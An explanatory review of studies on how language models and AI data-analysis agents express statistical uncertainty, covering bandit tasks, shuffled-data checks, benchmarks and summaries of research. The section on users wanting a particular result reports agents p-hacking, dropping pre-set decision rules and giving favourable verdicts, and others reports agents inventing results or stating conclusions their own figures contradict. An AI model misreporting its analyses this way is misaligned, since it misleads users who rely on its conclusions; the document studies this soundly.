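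A low score does not always mean that a report was overconfident. One report gave readers a reasonable warning that small event counts limited the precision of its results, but both kinds of judge gave it only 0.5 because it did not state the sample size or say whether it was adequate. The guideline on balance is also a questionable measure of reliability, because a comparison of 9,000 prisoners with 1,000 fails it despite having plenty of cases. Explaining a wide interval already conveys much of what a small sample implies, and GPT-5-mini usually did this fairly well, with scores of about 0.8 for intervals.

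Komarla also gives the LLM judge's scores for two reports on weak results. In one, the odds ratio for drug crimes was 0.48 with an interval from 0.09 to 2.38, which is compatible with a large disparity in either direction. The judge gave both reports full marks for explaining the odds-ratio interval and 0.75 for sample size, its highest score for any report on that item. GPT-5-mini may have been more careful when its data were thin, but two selected examples can't establish this. Komarla left a proper test of small samples to future work.

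The study covers one fairly small model, GPT-5-mini, and uses it as its own judge, which is an obvious weakness. The judge scored most items lower than people did, so it was not noticeably lenient, but the human scores are better evidence. Komarla did not score any reports written by people, so it is unclear whether a statistician or a busy lawyer would have discussed sample size more fully. GPT-5-mini also had instructions to flag limitations, and a model asked only to summarize a table might mention them less.

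Komarla notes a related problem with ambiguous data, which is that current models struggle to present conflicting signals without resolving them too early.

### Settling on an option after a few trials

Other researchers have studied how models handle small samples by having them make decisions based on those samples. In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the chosen option. Early on, the player has to decide how much to trust very few results.

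In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) set up a bandit task in which a model handed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each of 50 rounds, the model saw how many questions each agent had received and how well that agent had done. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 times. They mostly settled on one agent within a few rounds and stayed with it, so the better agent tended to get either nearly all the questions or almost none.

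A player that always chooses the agent with the higher success rate so far can get stuck with the worse one. If the better agent gets its first question wrong and the other gets its first one right, the player will never return to the better agent, so its record stays at zero out of one. With these success rates, that happens in a fifth of games in which the player starts by trying each agent once.

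Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound, which avoids this problem by adding a bonus to each option's success rate. The bonus is larger for options with fewer trials, so the algorithm retries options that start badly. It gave most of its questions to the better agent.

The models' mistake was to stop checking while the evidence was still weak. A standard significance test would need nearly 400 questions per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50%. Even if each agent answered 25 questions, the worse one would come out ahead about a fifth of the time, so picking the wrong agent is not in itself a sign of poor reasoning.

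Instructions to explore may help, but the findings conflict. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to a worse option when the prompt does not tell them to explore, and suggests that they need a direct instruction. In a more complex task, Choi and colleagues told models to balance exploring with using what they had learned, and the models often did worse than choosing agents at random.

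*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two planets to look for gold. In one version, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. People in an earlier experiment had divided their choices about evenly between two equal options. With the least random settings, in 90 to 97% of games the models chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds. They almost always began with planet X, and finding gold there early made them more likely to stay. After a round without gold, they switched only 3 to 9% of the time.

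Wang and colleagues then fitted a learning model to the choices, in which each result moves a planet's estimated value part of the way towards that result and the player tends to choose the planet with the higher estimate. In the best fit, the estimates changed slowly and the player chose the higher one about as consistently as the learning model allowed, so a small early lead could determine the choices for a whole game.

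Sticking with one planet did not lower the models' scores when the planets were equally good. It also worked well when one planet gave gold 75% of the time and the other 25%. At good settings, the models found gold in about 73 or 74 rounds out of 100, against an expected 75 for a player who always chose the better planet. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning first. A model that can do so might behave differently.

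Results also vary a lot between models. In *TextBandit* (2025), the small open model Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time, compared with 38% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 25% for Phi-2. These models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, and they often stuck with an option they had first picked at random.

Training a model on bandit tasks does not necessarily stop it from committing to an option too early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that trained models earned more overall than the untrained model but were more likely to abandon the best option for the rest of a game. Higher average earnings therefore do not show that a model handles thin evidence better, because they can rise even if it gives up too early on some good options.

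A bandit task is also a poor measure of expressed certainty. The player has to choose an option, and choosing the one that is slightly ahead is often sensible even when the player is very unsure. These studies measured the models' choices, and a model that keeps choosing one agent might still write that it had too little evidence to rank the two.

### Ratings and review counts

Shopping is more like ranking clinics, because a product's star rating is an average that may come from ten reviews or ten thousand. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and found that the models treated ratings as nearly decisive and responded to them far more strongly than people do. It also cites earlier research in which ratings were often only weakly related to more objective measures of quality.

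*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also looked at review counts. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products with higher ratings and products with more reviews, but small differences in rating had large effects. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an extra 0.1 stars raised the chance to 23% with Claude, 26% with GPT-4.1 and 16% with Gemini. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, the average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.2 stars, twice the difference that affected these choices.

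Favouring products with many reviews could mean favouring popular products. For a shopper who uses the number of reviews to judge how far to trust a rating, thousands of reviews should count in favour of a product rated 4.8 and against one rated 2.1, because they make both ratings more convincing. An experiment could distinguish these two behaviours by varying the number of reviews separately for highly and poorly rated products.

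No published study appears to have run the fixed-rates test on models, changing only the number of reviews, survey respondents or trials and checking whether the wording changes too. Researchers could adapt Zhan and Savani's experiments on people. One version could keep a survey at 3,000 people, change only the number who are over 80, and check whether a model describes that group's results more cautiously when it contains only a dozen people.

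## Conclusions that AI agents draw from datasets

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset and then reports a conclusion. Unlike a model that summarizes a finished table, an agent can get the analysis wrong as well as misreport the results.

Suppose someone gives an agent data on Californian schools and asks whether schools with smaller classes get better results. The agent first turns the question into something it can calculate, such as the change in test scores for each extra student per teacher. It then picks the columns, deals with missing or odd values, and chooses which other factors to adjust for, such as family income. It fits a statistical model, which returns an estimate, a confidence interval and a p-value. Finally, it turns those figures into a sentence or a plain "yes" or "no".

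An AI agent can leave out uncertainty at several points when it reports a conclusion. A confidence interval covers sampling error in the analysis the agent ran, but not uncertainty about the choices behind that analysis. If the agent tries five models and reports one, the reader doesn't learn about the other four. And if it answers only "yes", the reader can't tell whether the p-value was 0.049 or one in a million.

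An agent can reach an unsupported conclusion through a wrong analysis, whose figures don't answer the question, or through overconfident reporting, where it claims more than sound figures support. Most studies of agents measure a mixture of the two.

AI agents now seem to have more trouble choosing methods and drawing conclusions than running code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Given the original data and code, the agents reproduced published results fairly reliably. The study did not test whether they could choose suitable methods or reach correct conclusions themselves. In *StatABench* (2026), Zhu, Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% of 404 statistics questions correctly. The mistakes they describe across models include choosing the wrong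 test and misreading p-values.

### Real data and shuffled data

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested whether an agent's conclusions depend on the data at all. They used 11 datasets from published research, each paired with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, analysed each dataset, gave a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and explained its reasoning. They told it to take statistical significance into account and to answer "no" when there was no evidence of a relationship.

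The agent analysed each real dataset 100 times and a shuffled version another 100 times. Shuffling every column separately keeps all the values but breaks the links between columns, so one child's age ends up beside another child's answers. Any pattern that remains is due to chance, so the agent should answer "no".

The researchers also made small changes that they thought should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", swapped the names around, or opened the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was yes or that it was no. They made each of these five changes in 20 of the 100 runs. Swapping the names could easily mislead a careful person too, since a column headed "age" might then contain something else. But the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on any real dataset.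 Most of the variation was between runs with the same type of change.

Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The "Yes check" tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is reliably above 50. They drew 100 scores at random from the 100 they had, allowing repeats, and did this 10,000 times. A dataset passed if fewer than 5% of these samples averaged 50 or less.

The "Overlap check" compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data:

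OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smooth curves showing how often the agent gave each score x between 0 and 100, and the area under each curve is 1. The formula takes the lower of the two curves at every score, so the result is the area they share. An overlap near 0 means the agent scored real data and noise very differently, and one near 1 means it scored them alike. A dataset needed an overlap below 0.2 to pass, a cutoff the researchers chose themselves.

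| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher student ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
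| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins contests between monkey groups? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
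| Does having children make affairs less likely? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of the majority vary with age and culture? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. But the agent answered "yes" in at least one run on the real data for all 11, so someone who ran it only once could have got a "yes" to any of these questions.

The averages are more reassuring. They ranged from 7 to 32 on shuffled data, so the agent usually recognized noise. It also usually said "no" on the real data for the five datasets that passed neither check. Failing the checks therefore means that a "yes" from a single run would have been unreliable, not that the agent habitually overclaimed on that dataset.

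The checks can need many runs. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same classification as all 100, but the mortgage dataset, whose average was just above 50, needed almost all 100.

The agent also said "yes" to very weak relationships in some datasets. Rewolinski and colleagues built versions of the datasets in which the explanatory columns accounted for only 1% of the variation in the outcome. The average score on these versions was still above 50 for the red card and mortgage datasets. A "yes" is correct if the question is whether any relationship exists, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the effect is large enough to matter.

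### How noise became a "yes"

Most of the "yes" answers on shuffled data had one of two causes. In some runs, the agent misread statistical significance. In one shuffled version of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children had affairs, compared with 24.7% of people with children. The agent calculated a p-value of 0.78 for the difference and 0.87 after adjusting for other factors, but wrote that the data provided evidence of fewer affairs among parents and gave a score of 80. This is a clear case of overconfident reporting, because the agent printed the correct figures next to a conclusion they contradict.

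In other runs the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. With the shuffled data on children's copying, it fitted two models, each with an effect for age and comparisons between eight sites. Age made no difference in either model, and sites differed significantly only in the second, where the smallest p-value was about 0.006. The agent reported strong evidence of cultural variation and gave a score of 70. Even if every figure in its report was correct, the agent's conclusion did not account for the roughly 16 comparisons it had made. Sixteen independent tests on pure noise have a 56% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

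A shuffled version of the chimpanzee data is a less clear case. The agent found that males cracked nuts at half the rate of females (p = 0.012) and that neither age nor help had a significant effect. It called this "modest evidence" about sex, pointed out that only seven sessions involved help, and gave a "weak yes" with a score of 60. The wording is reasonably cautious. The case is unclear partly because the question covers three effects at once and doesn't specify how many of them a "yes" requires.

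Rewolinski and colleagues also looked for where runs diverge, using a different agent system that divides an analysis into steps. GPT-5-mini rated how similar pairs of runs were at each step. The runs agreed most about which variable to study, less about what to adjust for and which model to fit, and least about the conclusion. Some of the disagreement about the conclusion must come from the earlier steps. But an agent also has to weigh conflicting results and commit to an answer at that step, and the affairs example shows that it can go wrong there even when the earlier steps are sound.

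People also disagree about the red-card dataset, which 29 teams of researchers had analysed in an earlier project. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the agent's scale, and 76% of the reports scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. The higher share of agent runs above 50 is weak evidence that agents say "yes" more readily than people. With only 29 teams, the 95% interval for the human share runs from 58 to 88%, and the comparison covers one dataset, whose published results the model may have seen in training.

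### Asking an agent how stable its answer is

Running an agent 100 times to check its conclusion would be unnecessary if the agent could tell when that conclusion was unreliable. Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether it could by having a second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex review each finished analysis, including the code, without running anything. The reviewer had to imagine 100 repeats with slightly different but reasonable choices and estimate how many would give a higher score. The researchers compared its estimates with the share of actual runs that scored higher.

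The correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data (1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none), so the ratings were less informative on noise, where a user would most need a warning. Most ratings fell between 30 and 70, a range that gives the user very little information about whether another run would agree. The problem was therefore vagueness more than overconfidence.

The question was also unusual because it concerned the direction in which repeats would move rather than whether the conclusion was likely to be true. A simpler question might have worked better. The reviewer that gave the ratings also saw only one analysis at a time. A reviewer that could compare several runs would have direct evidence of how much they varied.

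### Choosing the right test

Shuffled data have a known answer, but they can't show whether an agent picks a suitable method for real data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark for testing this. Its 425 tasks come from economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset. The agent chooses a method, runs it in the statistics language R, reports a p-value and decides whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect at the 0.05 level. The researchers compare the p-value and decision with those of an expert-checked reference analysis. They also added data-quality problems to some datasets.

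In one example, the question was whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. The dataset contains a few extreme points. GPT-5.4 identified them but still fitted a linear regression, and it reported a highly significant association that those points had created. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant association.

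Choosing the regression was a mistake. But GPT-5.4 had already found the information it needed to write an honest conclusion, such as "the association depends on a few extreme tumours". A better conclusion could have made up for much of this mistake, even without a better test.

P-Bench has two scores. The lenient one counts how often the agent makes the right decision, and the strict one also requires an accurate p-value. To compare p-values, Miao and colleagues convert each one to a z-score, z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and smaller p-values give larger z-scores. The strict score requires the agent's z-score to be less than 0.5 away from the correct one.

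| Model, percentage correct in a single attempt | Easy tasks, decision | Easy tasks, decision and p-value | Hard tasks, decision | Hard tasks, decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| The same model after training (Fisher-R1-7B) | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
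| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| The same model after training (Fisher-R1-14B) | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 58.3% of the hard tasks, a poor result given that tossing a coin would be right half the time. Even when its decision was right, its p-value was often far from the reference. An agent that reports p = 0.0001 when the reference is 0.04 makes the right decision but presents the evidence as much stronger than it is. The strict score penalizes this error, but it penalizes p-values that are too high in the same way, so it can't show whether agents tend to overstate the evidence.

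### Training on the strength of evidence

Miao and colleagues trained two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to do better. They created 8,642 simulated tasks with known answers, varying the method, the sample size and whether the effect was absent, borderline or medium-sized. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced worked analyses for some of them, and the small models first learned to imitate the 3,851 that passed quality checks. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward was:

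R = 0.9 × exp(−|z(p) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × c

Here p is the reported p-value, p* is the correct one, and c is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The formula caps z-scores at 5. An attempt that lacks reasoning, code or a readable answer scores zero.

The weights make judging the strength of the evidence accurately count much more than being on the correct side of 0.05. If the correct p-value is 0.06, a model that reports 0.04 makes the wrong decision but scores 0.76 because its p-value is nearly right, while a model that reports 0.50 makes the right decision but scores only 0.37. A reward based only on the decision would rank the second model higher.

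After training, the 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on the strict score. With imitation alone, it scored lower, at 30.2% on easy tasks and 14.3% on hard ones. Even the better of the two trained models failed the strict test on two-thirds of the hard tasks.

Much of the improvement came from a drop in operational failures, such as not producing a usable answer. In one attempt at all 425 tasks, the smaller model's operational failures fell from 185 to 36, its errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29, and its strict successes rose from 124 to 212.

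P-Bench and the training score the analysis but not the wording of the report, so a model could calculate p = 0.04 correctly and still write that the study "proves" an effect without penalty. The benchmark also treats one reference analysis as correct. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the reward because they accept that several methods may be defensible for the same task, but a model still loses marks if it uses a defensible method that gives a different p-value.

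### One dataset, many defensible answers

Sound analyses of the same data can differ widely. Of the 29 teams that studied the red-card data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of project with agents, running 4,946 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The datasets were the red-card data, a trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers, and American election surveys with a question about television news and political views. For each dataset, every run had to estimate the same quantity and say whether the data supported the hypothesis.

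A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each run's report against its code and output, and passed 3,303 runs (67%). The others had faults such as invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or missing measures of uncertainty. Even among the runs that passed, agents reached different conclusions about whether the hypothesis held and, in the election data, about the direction of the effect. The differences came from choices such as which factors to adjust for and whether to combine survey years.

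Most of this variation doesn't come from wrong analysis or from overconfident reporting in the usual sense. A report can describe a sound analysis accurately, include its 95% interval and still understate the uncertainty, because the interval leaves out what other sound analyses would have found. Readers can't tell from a single run how widely those findings would vary. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the results of many runs along with the prompts.

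Their study also varied what the agents were told about the hypothesis. Telling them that it was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while instructing them to search for supporting evidence made a large one. The share of runs that backed the hypothesis was higher under the prompt that pushed hardest for support than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 23% under the neutral one, and it flagged overclaimed findings far more often. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

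Agents' answers vary less when they have fewer decisions to make. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate.

### When the user wants a particular result

P-hacking is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, and then reporting that one. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex would p-hack, using four published political science datasets with little or no effect. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty,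 they tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater in studies whose design left more choices open.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' estimates separately from the conclusions they drew. The study ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent did 20 runs per prompt. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in two runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in three. A similar share of human teams, eight of 72, reached that conclusion. The low rates also fit the estimates, most of which had intervals that included zero.

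The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Of Claude Code's 20 verdicts, 18 then favoured the hypothesis, up from two. Its estimates hardly changed. The average share that were significant in the expected direction rose from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Codex's favourable verdicts rose from three to five, which could also be due to chance. Telling the agents only that they believed in the hypothesis had no clear effect on either.

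Claude Code's plans and reports show how this happened. Under the neutral prompt, it quoted a rule that it had set in advance in half of its conclusions, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, it did so in only two of the 20. Twelve of the plans contained no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support for the hypothesis. Claude Code more often left out the rule, so nothing in the plan prevented a favourable verdict. It seldom loosened a rule it had written down.

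This is the clearest evidence that an agent's reporting can go wrong separately from its analysis. Anyone who checked only Claude Code's estimates would have seen almost no effect from the instruction. But the user had asked for favourable results, so the experiment shows how far an agent will comply with such a request. The neutral runs better show what it does unprompted.

Balani and Panda gave an unnamed model finished statistics to interpret, so any error had to come from interpretation rather than analysis. They invented four datasets. One showed a real effect, one showed an apparent effect that another factor explained, one showed no effect in a thorough test, and one had a result from only 24 cases, which could not settle the question. They combined each dataset with four prompts, collected 30 responses to each combination, and had an LLM judge compare every response with the correct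 interpretation.

With a neutral prompt, the model misinterpreted the data in one of 120 responses, which was about the 24 cases. When prompted to look as hard as possible for signs of a meaningful result, it misinterpreted the 24 cases every time. In most of these responses, it mentioned the small sample but still called the result a clean or credible finding of no effect, which 24 cases can't establish. Altman and Bland warned doctors about this mistake in 1995.

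Pressure in the other direction produced underconfidence. When told to criticize as harshly as possible, the model cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing reasons such as the sample size and suspiciously uniform results. It averaged 9.6 hedging words per response, compared with 4.6 under the neutral prompt. Under the harsh prompt, it also misinterpreted the 24 cases in 70% of responses. No prompt led the model to misinterpret the apparent effect that another factor explained, perhaps because the statistics it received pointed directly to that factor.

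## Lost hedges and broadened claims in summaries of research

Researchers choose how firmly to state each finding in a paper, so testers can compare a model's summary with the paper's wording instead of working out for themselves what the data support. Suppose a paper reports, "Among 40 nurses at one hospital, shorter shifts may have reduced medication errors." The summary "Among 40 nurses at one hospital, shorter shifts reduced medication errors" covers the same people but states the finding with more certainty, a fault known as certainty inflation. "Shorter shifts may reduce medication errors" keeps the hedge but overgeneralizes, because it covers nurses everywhere. "Shorter shifts reduce medication errors" drops the hedge and overgeneralizes.

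Researchers have mostly measured lost hedges and broadened claims separately. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted broadened claims, whether or not they contained a hedge. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared how sure a text sounded before and after a model rewrote it.

### How often models broaden a conclusion

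Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and six newer ones that they tried in March 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 based on 200 abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. Half the abstracts came from general medical journals such as the Lancet, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as Nature.

Two coders checked each text's statement of results for generics such as "parental warmth is protective", claims in the present tense and recommendations to act. They labeled the text's conclusion "generalized" if they found at least one of these and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher classified 100 texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement was high, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

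The main score is the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the share of abstracts with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarize them, 65 of its summaries had one, so its score was 45 percentage points. This is a net figure, since ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

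| Increase in generalized conclusions, 100 medical abstracts (percentage points) | Simple prompt | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
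| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |

The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Most often, they replaced a quantified claim with a generic, which describes a group without saying how many of its members the claim covers. Peters and colleagues later suggested that models may do this because they overrate how credible generics are. In one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the time limit.

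The models had more conclusions to broaden in the medical abstracts than in those from multidisciplinary journals, where 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo added 30 generalized conclusions to the medical abstracts and a net three to the multidisciplinary ones. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts, so the high scores may not carry over to fields where researchers write more broadly.

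### Comparison with people, and Claude's better record

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model and expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The expert summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes research for doctors, and the model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

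An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It does not mean that broad conclusions were nearly five times as common, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. If half of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did. For Llama 3.3, Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39, but the raw counts are 89 of 100 summaries and 20 of 100 abstracts, or about four and a half times as many.

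The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but specialists wrote them for other specialists. People who promote research may be less careful. Utrecht University's press release about this study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, said that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although Peters and Chin-Yee had not judged whether the broader conclusions were wrong.

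The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did broaden conclusions, less often than most of its rivals. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the Claude models for summarizing science and report that none of the three differed significantly from the abstracts. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose p-value was 0.064. ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same score and a p-value of 0.047, and they listed it among the models that overgeneralize. The result is clearer when each summary is compared with its own abstract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed two, and if both changes were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 28,000 tests.

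Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts, Llama's score rose from 31 to 69 between versions and Claude's from −1 to 20, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on models released since then. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. He calls this an anecdotal check, and one article is not enough to tell whether the problem has shrunk.

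### Asking for accuracy

Telling the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a generalized conclusion to 1.9 times those with a simple request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's score rose from 26 to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Asking models to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall, although it raised DeepSeek's score and lowered Llama 3.3's.

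Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may show something like the human tendency to think of a pink elephant when told not to. Summary length is another possible explanation, because a summary counted as generalized if it made even one broad claim. A prompt that produced longer summaries would therefore have raised the count even if the models worded each claim as before. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

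The result also depends on one wording of the request. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought that analyzing the prompts more deeply might have improved or clarified the results. Peters and Chin-Yee also list the small number of prompts as a limitation.

### How to measure a change in certainty

Counting hedges is a poor way to detect certainty inflation, because "show" can become "prove" without any hedge disappearing. Belem and colleagues instead start from the certainty c that a whole text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original x and a rewrite y, the change is:

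δ = c(y) − c(x)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Nobody can observe c directly, so its value has to come from a rating.

The researchers first tried classifiers that score one text at a time. The scores fell when a sentence became less certain but barely rose when it became more certain. One classifier gave a sentence with "suggested" a certainty of 0.997, which left little room for the score to rise. The same sentence with "strongly support" scored 0.999.

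Belem and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without being told which was the original. It explained what made each text sound certain or uncertain, then chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped. If the two answers pointed in opposite directions, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

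The researchers checked the judge against 129 people, each of whom compared 20 pairs of texts from a set of 240. People often disagreed about which text sounded more confident, so the researchers used the average opinion as the standard. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with that average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge therefore predicts how confident a text sounds to readers in general at least as well as one more reader would, but any single rating may be wrong.

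The judge is least accurate when a rewrite is as certain as the original. In an early test, it correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences edited to sound less certain and 91 of 100 edited to sound more certain. But among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain. A measured distortion rate of around 13% could therefore be mostly judge error. The errors may lean towards inflated certainty, although nine against four is too few to tell.

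The choice of measure also matters in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models wrote paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts from memory. The paper defines an overclaim as a statement that exaggerates scope, exclusivity or certainty. Models with extra training on scientific papers used more certain wording than general ones but, on average, assigned lower probabilities to their own words. The difference in wording was tiny, though. One small model's certainty score rose from 4.77 to 4.82 on a six-point scale after the training. The scores also came from a tool whose developers had built one of the classifiers that Belem and colleagues found insensitive to rising certainty.

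### What happens when a model rewrites a sentence

Belem and colleagues' main experiment used 397 one-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them uncertain. Single sentences leave a model little room to add or omit content. Five models each paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a New York Times journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients.

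| Model | Findings paraphrased, % distorted | Findings as news, % distorted | X-ray sentences paraphrased, % distorted | X-ray sentences simplified, % distorted | Increases in certainty per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
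| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

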